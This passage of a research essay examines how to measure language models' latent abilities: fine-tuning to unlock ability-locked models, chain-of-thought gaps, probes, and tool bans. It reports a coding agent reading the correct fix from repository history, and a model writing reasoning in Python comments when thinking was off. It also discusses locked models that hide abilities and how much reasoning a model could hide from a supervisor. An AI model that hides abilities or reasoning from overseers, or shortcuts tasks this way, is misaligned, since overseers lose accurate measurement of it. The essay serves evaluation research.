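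A tester can also ask the model about facts that the training examples don't contain. If training on biology questions improves its answers to history questions, the model can't have learned the history from those examples. Success on new problems of the same kind is much weaker evidence that the model had the ability before training. GPT-2 Small multiplied pairs of numbers it had never seen, but it could have learned a general method from the training problems.

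Training on deliberately flawed examples is another useful check. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B. On two of the four tasks, correctness rose slightly even when the training examples came from the weak model that the locked model had learned to imitate. The locked models can't have learned all of the improvement from the examples. For multiplication, a tester could briefly fine-tune a model on replies that have the right format but wrong products. If its score on new problems then rose well above zero, the training must have released an ability the model already had. A score that stayed at zero would be weak evidence of a missing ability, since the model might have learned to give wrong products.

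Researchers could also use the same examples to train a second network that certainly lacks the ability, such as one of the same design with random weights. If it learned the task equally well, the examples would be enough to teach the task, and the original model's improvement would not be evidence of a hidden ability. Researchers with access to the original model's activations can also look for the intermediate results before training it.

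These tests may not clearly show whether a model has an ability when it has the parts but can't combine them. A network might compute every single-digit product in 4827 × 3916 but fail to add them up before it has to answer, much as models that had learned two invented facts could recall each one but not link them. Training on a few thousand examples might then supply only the missing connection. Whether that training reveals an ability or creates one is partly a matter of definition.

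If you want to know what other people could do with a model whose weights are public, the amount of training needed matters more than what that training is called. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computation. Wrong immediate answers from the released model can't rule this out.

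## What does the gap between scores with and without written reasoning measure?

Models answer many questions correctly only when they can write first. The CoT gap is a model's accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy without one. On the 907 competition problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when answering immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens, a gap of 45.4 points.

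Both scores depend on how the model is tested. Counting to 300 after each problem raised the score without written reasoning to 51.0%, cutting the gap to 39.6 points. A larger token budget might raise the score with written reasoning, but probably not above 98%, because Greenblatt thinks more than 2% of his reference answers are likely to be wrong.

The size of the gap can depend heavily on how the tester removes the reasoning. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning on the 2025 AIME. The model still scored 46.3% when it could reply freely, but 0% when its reply had to continue from "Thus, the answer is". With its reasoning in place, it scored about 88% either way. The gap is therefore 42 points with free replies and 89 with the forced opening, because a model that replies freely can reason again in its reply.

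### Equal totals, different problems

A gap is a difference between two totals, so it doesn't show which problems make up each total. Opus 4.5's percentages correspond to about 410 problems solved immediately and 822 solved with reasoning. These totals fit any of the combinations in this table:

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right immediately | 325 to 410 | 0 to 85 | 410 |
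| Wrong immediately | 412 to 497 | 0 to 85 | 497 |
| Total | 822 | 85 | 907 |

The gap is the bottom-left cell minus the top-right one, which is always 412 problems. It is the same whether reasoning made the model miss none of the problems it would have got right immediately or as many as 85 of them. Similarly, a gap of zero could mean that reasoning changed nothing or that it helped and hurt equally often.

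Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the overall score. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs with the same 84% agreement at its default setting and with about four times as much reasoning. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's score on sums of two facts by only about three points, but Brauer and colleagues found that counting filler turned a wrong answer into a right one on 135 of 1,500 questions. The p-value they report implies that roughly 80 answers changed from right to wrong.

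Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked for such reversals between the effort levels of eight recent models. They counted a GPQA-Diamond question as solved if the model answered it correctly at least once in four attempts. When the open-weight model Inkling went from low to medium effort, it gained 21 solved questions and lost 5, a net gain of 16. On 89 computer-terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5 and lost 8 when its effort rose from "high" to "xhigh".

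Some of these losses are luck, since a model that solves a task half the time will often succeed at one effort level and fail at the next. Sun and colleagues ran each terminal task only once per level, and in a separate check with four runs, the reversals were about as common as expected by chance. So they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder.

### What could fill the gap

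Writing before answering changes several things at once, and each could account for part of the gap.

| What writing may add | A comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| More steps in sequence | Real reasoning against filler of the same length |
| More room for parallel work | Filler against nothing |
| Stored partial results | A finished chain with some of its contents hidden or shuffled |
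| Checking and retrying | The first answer in the chain against the last |
| A familiar way of working | The model's own chain against one from another model |

Extra tokens alone seem to explain little of the gap between Opus 4.5's scores with and without written reasoning. Filler text recovered 5.8 of the 45.4 points, and adding more filler didn't help. The model scored 50.2% when the filler was counting to 3,000.

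Chen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on AIME problems, replacing each chain of thought with random tokens and then forcing an answer. The models scored 0%, 0% and 12.5% with random tokens, and between 78% and 91% with their own reasoning. The content of the reasoning evidently matters, at least on problems this hard.

The order of the text matters much less once the reasoning is finished. When the researchers shuffled the lines of each chain, no model lost more than half a point on the AIME. They describe this as true in all three of their subject areas, but their figures for programming problems show losses of 2 to 10 points. On the AIME, they then hid parts of GPT-OSS-120B's chains, with these results:

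| What the model could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole chain | 91.3% |
| The chain with every letter masked | 96.0% |
| The chain with the correct answer masked | 73.3% |
| The chain with every digit masked | 0% |

The model therefore relies mostly on numbers written earlier in the chain. One of the published chains ends by adding 21 and 49. If the 70 is masked, the model only has a small addition left, which helps explain how it can score 73.3% without seeing the answer.

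The chains came from ordinary reasoning, in which each line could use the results of the lines before it. Shuffling the lines afterwards tests how a model gets an answer from completed work. It doesn't show that models could have produced the lines in any order, or how much of the gap comes from writing the steps in sequence.

Chains from another model give similar results. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave the reasoning of three stronger models to four weaker ones, one tenth at a time. With the complete chain, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' AIME scores on average, although the weakest solved only 16% of the problems alone. The weaker models were mostly copying the answer from the chain. When they had to answer immediately from a partial chain, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the chain had stated the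 answer.

When the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of their first correct answers came before the chain had stated the answer. The partial chain gave them a start, but they still had to work out the rest in writing. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the chain had stated the answer. Those models often knew enough to choose an option without being given the answer.

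A model may also benefit more from reasoning written in a familiar style. *CoT-X* (2025) reports that chains of thought transfer better between models of the same family, and suggests that related models write and read reasoning in compatible formats. The effect of familiarity is hard to separate from differences in the quality of the chains.

### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. A chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. In their own tests of 14 models, up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

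They also split symbolic problems into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, such as solving them. Written reasoning helped mainly with execution, which fits the idea that the text stores partial results. The lack of a gain on commonsense questions also fits, because those questions have few partial results to store.

These models predate most reasoning models. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared newer models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in accuracy by the multiple of tokens used, so five extra points for five times the tokens counts as 1. This ratio was highest on the AIME and low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They conclude that a task's structure predicts the benefit of reasoning better than its difficulty does, because more reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned.

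Their ratio does not measure the CoT gap, because a model that gains many points can still score poorly on it by writing a lot. The baseline models could also write steps in their replies. Under Chen and colleagues' stricter test, the gap on GPQA-Diamond is 22 to 32 points for the three models.

Comparing scores across effort levels gives more detail than comparing reasoning on with reasoning off, though the lowest level usually still includes some reasoning. The table combines results from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* and two other studies. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses visual questions that require careful inspection of an image.

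| Task | Model | Score at lowest and highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% → 95.6% |
| Word meanings | Grok 4.3 | 93.1% → 92.9% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% → 84.3% |
| Grading proofs | GPT-OSS-120B | 72% → 84% |
| Visual questions | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% → 10.6% |

GPT-5.5 gains little on word meanings because it is nearly always right already. On the visual questions, where the lowest setting was no reasoning, it gains only eight points because it usually fails either way. *An Exam for Active Observers* attributes those failures to not extracting the right evidence from the image, which more text can't fix. A small gap suggests strong internal computation only if the score without reasoning is high, and even then the model may be recalling answers.

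Most of these curves flatten towards the top. Wani and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from "high" to "xhigh" added 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond. *GIM* (2026) estimates the benefit of each increase in effort on a logistic scale, where a gain of 0.42 raises a 50% chance of success to about 60%. The last increase added 0.012 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Going from low to medium effort added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive questions and 0.37 on quantitative ones, so the benefit of reasoning in current models is not confined to mathematics.

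More reasoning effort can also change the actions a model takes as an agent. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs where the repository's history contained the correct fix. The model read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning seems to have come from reading the existing fix.

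Turning reasoning off can also make a model take more actions. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The work had moved from hidden reasoning to the extra actions, so the score with reasoning off is a poor estimate of what the model can do internally.

### Does a small gap mean that the reasoning is idle?

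If a model scores the same with and without a chain of thought, the chain may not be affecting its answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting each chain off after each sentence in turn and asking for an answer at that point. If that answer already matches the one given after the full chain, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect the final answer. The last column shows roughly how often a cut chain led to a different answer, averaged over the cut points.

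| Task | CoT gap, in points | Different answer after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 15.3 | 44% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 1.0 | 26% |
| MMLU | 3.8 | 12% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | −4.7 | 12% |
| Easy school science | 0.8 | 2% |

The size of the gap doesn't show how much the model's answers depend on its written reasoning. On the logic questions, the gap was only one point, but the model depended on its reasoning more than it did on any other task except algebra. The reasoning must have changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as it corrected wrong ones, or else replaced one wrong answer with another. On the easy science questions, the gap was similar, but the reasoning hardly ever changed the answer.

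Lanham and colleagues got much the same ranking when they inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. They also found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of a model with 175 billion, perhaps because the larger model could more often produce the same answer without written reasoning.

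Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked inside two much newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods to predict the model's final choice from an unfinished chain of thought:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's activations.
- The researchers cut the chain short and made the model choose an option, as Lanham and colleagues had done.
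- A second language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and could reply "N/A" if it saw no sign of a final answer.

On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify the answer. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one case, the probe predicted the answer to a history question with more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

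On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods began near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on, most closely in DeepSeek-R1. The written steps seem to have been necessary on this benchmark.

The probe's early success on MMLU doesn't prove that the later text contributed nothing, because the model may not have been using the information that the probe read. The monitor also had a harder task, because it had to wait for the text to indicate an answer. The forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produced them. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut the number of tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU, so most of the text was unnecessary for most questions.

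Some questions did need the written reasoning. One asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. As the model wrote, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be correct in Python 2 rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Without that step, the model would have answered incorrectly.

### The claim that reasoning is latent

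*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in a model's activations and treat the written text as a partial report of it. The paper compares this view with two rivals. The first is that the written text is the reasoning. The second is that most of the gains come from more computation, whether as text, repeated attempts or something else.

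Wang supports his view with three kinds of evidence. Written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. Probes can find an answer in the activations before it appears in the text. And researchers have improved models' reasoning by changing their activations, without asking for a chain of thought. Wang concedes that few of these studies hold the amount of computation equal, and he calls his conclusion a default hypothesis.

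A simple comparison of scores with and without CoT can't decide between the three views, because a chain of thought adds text, changes the activations and increases computation all at once. Wang proposes six conditions to separate them:

- an unmodified baseline
- a change to the meaning of the written steps
- text of similar length without that meaning
- a targeted change to the activations
- a sham change to the activations
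- extra computation alone

Wang tested three models in this way, with matched budgets. Methods that act on activations did best on school mathematics problems, by 1.9 points. Methods that act on text did best by 2.3 points on questions where the model had to follow a written search plan, and extra computation did best by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. No method was clearly best on programming. Wang had predicted this pattern, but the paper's title seems too strong, since activation methods did best on only one of the four public benchmarks.

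Long problems are the main difficulty for Wang's view. When a problem needs more successive steps than one forward pass can perform, the text becomes part of the computation, which is why GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% when Chen and colleagues masked the digits in its chains of thought. Wang accepts that text can play this role when a task requires explicit steps. Many of the problems people give reasoning models may require them.

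Models built to reason in their activations support his view less than he suggests. He cites COCONUT, which feeds activations back in place of written steps, as evidence that such reasoning can beat a chain of thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models with COCONUT and a similar method called CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the latent steps. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps before their answers stopped changing.

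The latent models had also learned from written solutions that the ordinary no-CoT models never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models on the same data to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent steps. On the logic puzzles, scores with latent steps then differed from scores for immediate answers by at most 0.4 points. On school mathematics, written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than latent reasoning.

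These results are evidence against the usefulness of latent steps, but not against internal computation in general. The models solved most of the puzzles without latent or written steps, so whatever method they used ran in the ordinary forward passes. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most about a billion parameters.

### Computation between the written lines

Wang's three views all allow for internal computation while a model writes, since activations produce every token. A no-CoT score can't measure that computation, because the model wrote no reasoning for its activations to process. In the Python example, the model corrected its answer after writing 37 steps of text, none of which would have existed if it had answered immediately.

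A model that can answer a problem correctly without written reasoning may still work out the answer in writing when it is allowed to. Two models could solve exactly the same problems immediately and have identical CoT gaps, but differ in whether they work out those answers in writing when allowed.

Researchers have to examine a model as it writes its reasoning to learn what it computes at that stage. They can force answers at several points in the chain of thought, read the activations with probes, and change the activations partway through to see whether the remaining text or the answer changes.

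## What does taking away tools measure?

Developers often publish benchmark scores labeled "no tools". This restriction is much weaker than a ban on written reasoning, because a model without a calculator can still write out a long multiplication step by step. A no-tools score with chain of thought allowed therefore measures written reasoning and recall as well as internal computation. To isolate internal computation, a tester has to forbid both written reasoning and tools, and the effect of one ban can depend on whether the other also applies.

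### What each kind of tool supplies

A calculator or code interpreter supplies exact computation. Without one, a model has to carry out every step itself, and one mistake can make the result of a long calculation wrong. Search supplies facts, and files supply memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares software that tracks the state of a game for a model to a piece of paper on which a person writes down the board position.

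Search can also supply the answer itself. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that the stronger version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, was then available only on a website and tended to search the web. It often found published write-ups of problems that the tester wanted it to solve on its own.

Having to search for facts makes a task harder. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) took school mathematics problems and moved the given facts into a searchable database. Models such as GPT-5, which reason well when the facts are in the prompt, struggled when they had to look for them. A low score with search may therefore reflect poor searching rather than poor reasoning.

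Other tools improve what a model can see. CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, gives these scores for two models:

| Model | Without a tool | With a tool | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 77% | Image cropping |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 89% | Python |

Cropping lets a model examine one part of a chart at a time, so Opus 4.5's extra eight points may come from reading the chart more accurately rather than from reasoning better about it. The two models also had different tools, so the third column compares two combinations of model and tool. The second column compares the models more fairly, although both could presumably reason in writing.

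A few tools supply nothing from outside the model. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes agents with a "think tool", where they can write privately while working through the results of other tools. Removing all of such an agent's tools also removes some of its written reasoning.

### Two bans, four conditions

A tester who can allow or forbid both written reasoning and tools has four conditions to compare. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in each condition, with these invented results:

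| | No tools | Python allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 20 | 70 |
| Written reasoning allowed | 75 | 80 |

Without Python, the model solves 50 fewer problems if it can't reason in writing, but only 5 fewer if it can. A tester who tried only the bottom row would conclude that Python hardly matters. The model can do most of the computation either in writing or in code, so it needs only one of them.

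Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Write $s_{ct}$ for the score, where $c$ is 1 if the model may reason in writing and $t$ is 1 if it may use tools. The interaction is

$$I = (s_{11} - s_{10}) - (s_{01} - s_{00}),$$

which is 5 − 50 = −45 in the example. If $I$ were zero, the effects of the two bans would simply add up. A negative value means that writing and tools can partly replace each other, and a positive value means that each is more useful with the other.

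Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, found an apparent positive interaction. One of their puzzles was Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of coloured blocks by moving one top block at a time. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with thinking off and on. In the Python condition, the model had to write a program that solved the puzzle. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded with seven blocks.

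| Model | No tools | Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3, thinking off | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 3, thinking on | 2 | 5 |

DeepSeek-R1 failed every time without Python and succeeded every time with it, while DeepSeek-V3 gained only one success from Python. R1's reasoning seems to have been useful mainly for writing a correct program. But the two models were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of banning reasoning. Qwen 3 allows a cleaner comparison because thinking can be turned on or off in the same model. Its gain from Python differed by only one success between the two settings, which could easily be luck.

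These results can't isolate internal computation, because each move that a model writes can help it work out the next, even with thinking off.

Requiring a program also made the easiest puzzles harder for some models. With three blocks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded four times out of five without Python but only once out of five with it. Its score with Python stayed the same at every size up to 13 blocks, presumably because a program that works for three blocks also works for 13. Making Python optional might have avoided this loss, since the model could have solved the small puzzles directly.

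When a tool is optional, the score also depends on whether the model chooses to use it. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model used its tools in only 20% to 35% of attempts during training. Written reasoning can affect this choice. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking on tried to calculate the answer in its reasoning, reached a confident wrong answer and never called the code tool. With thinking off, the same model used the tool correctly.

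Banning tools can itself cause errors. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that training a model to reason better also makes it more likely to invent tool calls when it has no suitable tool, and that just switching from direct answers to step-by-step thinking has the same effect. A model that replies with a call to a nonexistent calculator will get no marks, even if it could have worked out the answer in writing.

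### Python as a notepad

It is hard to allow tools while forbidding written reasoning, because a model has to write text to call a tool and can reason in that text. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described an example in a tweet about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly wrote long comments in its Python code and then printed something simple. A commenter on an online forum later quoted the tweet, citing this as a case in which turning off the chain of thought barely hurt the score.

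Python ignores any text after a # sign. On a multiplication, the same trick might look like this:

```
# 4827 × 3000 = 14481000
# 4827 × 900 = 4344300, so the total so far is 18825300
print("continue")
```

Python returns only the word "continue" here and does no arithmetic. But the code comments stay in the conversation, so they work as an ordinary chain of thought.

Epoch's standard prompt doesn't forbid this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch tells the model in the prompt that it can "think out loud" and asks it to explain its reasoning before it submits an answer. Turning thinking off therefore removed only the separate thinking block. The prompt bans comments in the submitted answer, but not in code for the Python tool. The answer has to be a Python function, which may run for 30 seconds. A model could therefore leave some of the calculation to code even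 if Epoch took the Python tool away. The prompt is the same in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The small loss is also hard to interpret because the quoted tweet doesn't give the scores or identify the problems they cover. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, so a ban could lower its score there by less than 10 points. Claude Fable 5 later scored about 88%, so its score could fall much further.

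A tester who wants to allow computation but not written reasoning could replace Python with a calculator that accepts one expression per call. The tester would also need to limit the number of calls, because each result comes back as text that the model can use in its next step. With only one call, the model has to work out the whole expression internally, before or while writing the request.

### When a tool changes the question

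How informative a with-tools score is depends partly on what the questions were designed to test. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored higher with Python on two school competitions, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Epoch AI objected that these problems are meant to be solved by hand and may not be difficult with code. xAI had paid for Epoch's evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control.

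Epoch's example is the last problem on one of the 2025 AIME papers. It asks about triples of positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, none greater than $3^6 = 729$, for which $a^3 + b^3 + c^3$ is a multiple of $3^7 = 2187$. How many are there? No model in the independent tests that Epoch consulted had solved it without tools. A short program is enough:

```
from collections import Counter
r = [a**3 % 3**7 for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1)]
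n = Counter(r)
print(sum(n[-(x + y) % 3**7] for x in r for y in r))
```

The program lists the remainder of each cube, goes through every pair of cubes, and counts the third cubes that bring the total to a multiple of 2187. It prints 885735.

Someone solving the problem by hand can start by noticing that a cube always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Three cubes can therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or if exactly one is and the other two cubes leave remainders of 1 and 8. Of the triples that also meet the stricter condition, 531,441 are of the first kind and 354,294 are of the second. Without Python, the problem tests whether a model can find and carry out an argument like this one, usually in writing, whereas with Python it mostly tests whether the model can write a simple counting program.

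Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes web search as valid on that benchmark, because the problems aren't public and solvers may look up mathematical papers. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a web app with search and code, and six in Epoch's standard set-up, which offers Python but no search. Only four problems were in both sets of six. Search may have helped on some of the others, or the differences could be chance.

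### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about a ban on tools concerns four puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, wanted tasks whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $N$ disks need at least $2^N - 1$ moves |
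| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forward | $N$ of each colour need $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | More pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | More blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models could write at length, up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek, but could not run code. A program checked every move.

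On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size all the models scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

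Critics replied that the test had measured other things. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the longest answers could not fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is over the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,550, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

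The recorded errors fit this explanation poorly. Shojaee and colleagues found that on puzzles with eight disks, which need 255 moves, models typically made their first mistake around move 40. If the models understood the solution and were only shortening their output, we would not expect wrong moves. In a revised version of the study, they also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the collapse remained.

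Small errors could add up instead. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. At 99% per move, the chance of success falls steeply, from 73% with five disks to 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate evidently depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves. The model was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, so with a constant error rate it should usually have managed 50 moves of a larger puzzle. It got past 100 moves with ten disks, but went wrong in fewer than 50 with 12.

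Two of the criticisms concern the puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the original study marked models wrong for not solving those versions. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them, but pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one. The scoring accepted any valid solution, so models may have spent effort on a requirement that didn't affect their score.

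### What happened when the models could use code

The remaining criticism is that the ban on tools itself caused the collapse. Lawsen asked several models for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the full list of 32,767 moves. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini a River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat. Without tools, it failed and sometimes answered that such puzzles were impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved this puzzle by searching through the possible positions. There are at most 2,048 positions, since each of the ten people and the boat can be on either side.

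With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, there are about two trillion possible arrangements of the people and boat across the two banks, too many for a simple search. GPT-4o used a plausible rule that turned out to be wrong. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but ran a simulation, found the fault and switched to a method that keeps each pair together. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and repeating this solves the puzzle in 37 crossings. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models had failed at execution, not at reasoning.

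Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would have defeated the purpose of the study. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a correct program might show only that the model remembered it. The researchers compare the ban to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software could give the answer at once, but the teacher wants to know whether the students understand the method.

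Song and colleagues tested two ways of using code on the same puzzles. In one, the model wrote a program and Python ran it. In the other, the model wrote code-like instructions and worked through them itself. With nine disks, all four models succeeded in all five attempts when Python ran the program, and in none when they worked through the instructions themselves. The 511 moves would have taken about 5,000 tokens, which is within all four models' output limits. So the models could state a correct method but couldn't carry it out reliably for that long, which fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that supplying the method made no difference.

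Other results from the same study deserve less weight. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python usually solved River Crossing with seven to 13 pairs, and say they kept the original boat sizes. These puzzles are impossible with a three-seat boat, so either the boat was larger or the scoring accepted invalid solutions. Every model failed Checker Jumping with three checkers of each colour, even with Python. That puzzle has only 140 possible arrangements, which a simple search could cover almost instantly. A fault in the prompt or the scoring seems at least as likely to explain the failures as Song and colleagues' view that the puzzle is still too hard for the models.

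They also gave models a scratchpad, a note the model could pass to itself when continuing its answer in a new call. DeepSeek-R1 then solved Blocks World with nine blocks in four of five attempts, up from none, but its successes on the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks fell from five to three. Extra memory evidently helps only when a lack of memory was the obstacle, and using it can introduce new errors.

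Shojaee and colleagues' results are good evidence that reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long, exact sequences of moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) supports this: splitting the Tower of Hanoi into smaller stages didn't significantly improve performance. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that on tasks of this kind, leading models became less accurate as their written reasoning got longer, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. Models got further than that on the Tower of Hanoi, perhaps because its solution is common in training data.

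The critics showed that this weakness doesn't imply that a model can't find a solution. Lawsen's evidence is limited because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model may have recalled the solution. o4-mini corrected its own plan, which is harder to explain as recall, but this is a single case. Neither side's experiments measure latent capability, because the models could write freely. A model that loses track after 40 written moves might manage far fewer, or none, using only its activations.

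### Should testers measure the model together with its tools?

Some researchers would reject the no-tools score altogether. People use current models with code, search and files, so on this view tests should measure the whole system. Khan and colleagues argue that a text-only test turns a problem solver into a "human simulator" that has to write out thousands of steps.

*CORE-Bench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, shows how much the surrounding software can matter. The researchers who run its leaderboard first tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the benchmark's own agent software. Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They checked his results, fixed some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains. The first score had greatly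 understated what people could do with that model.

More tools don't always help, though. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) found that higher reasoning effort made coding assistants more reliable on the first attempt, but extra tools, such as browser-based testing tools, did not. A with-tools score applies only to the set of tools tested, so a tester who changes the set has to measure again.

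A with-tools score suits a company choosing a coding assistant. It also suits an evaluator worried about misuse, because people who want to cause harm will use tools too. A no-tools result can also inform such decisions. *The Deterministic Horizon* advises using tools to check exact tasks when errors are dangerous, because its fitted model implies that unaided reasoning on these tasks stays 95% reliable for only about 2.4 steps.

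A no-tools test that allows written reasoning suits a different question, such as whether a model can follow an argument or carry out a method without help. Teachers ask this about students, and researchers may ask it about a model that will sometimes work without a suitable program.

Neither test measures how much reasoning a model could hide from a supervisor, because tool calls and written steps both leave a record. For example, a supervisor could have read the comments Opus 4.5 wrote in its Python code.

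## How much do temperature, decoding and chance change the score?

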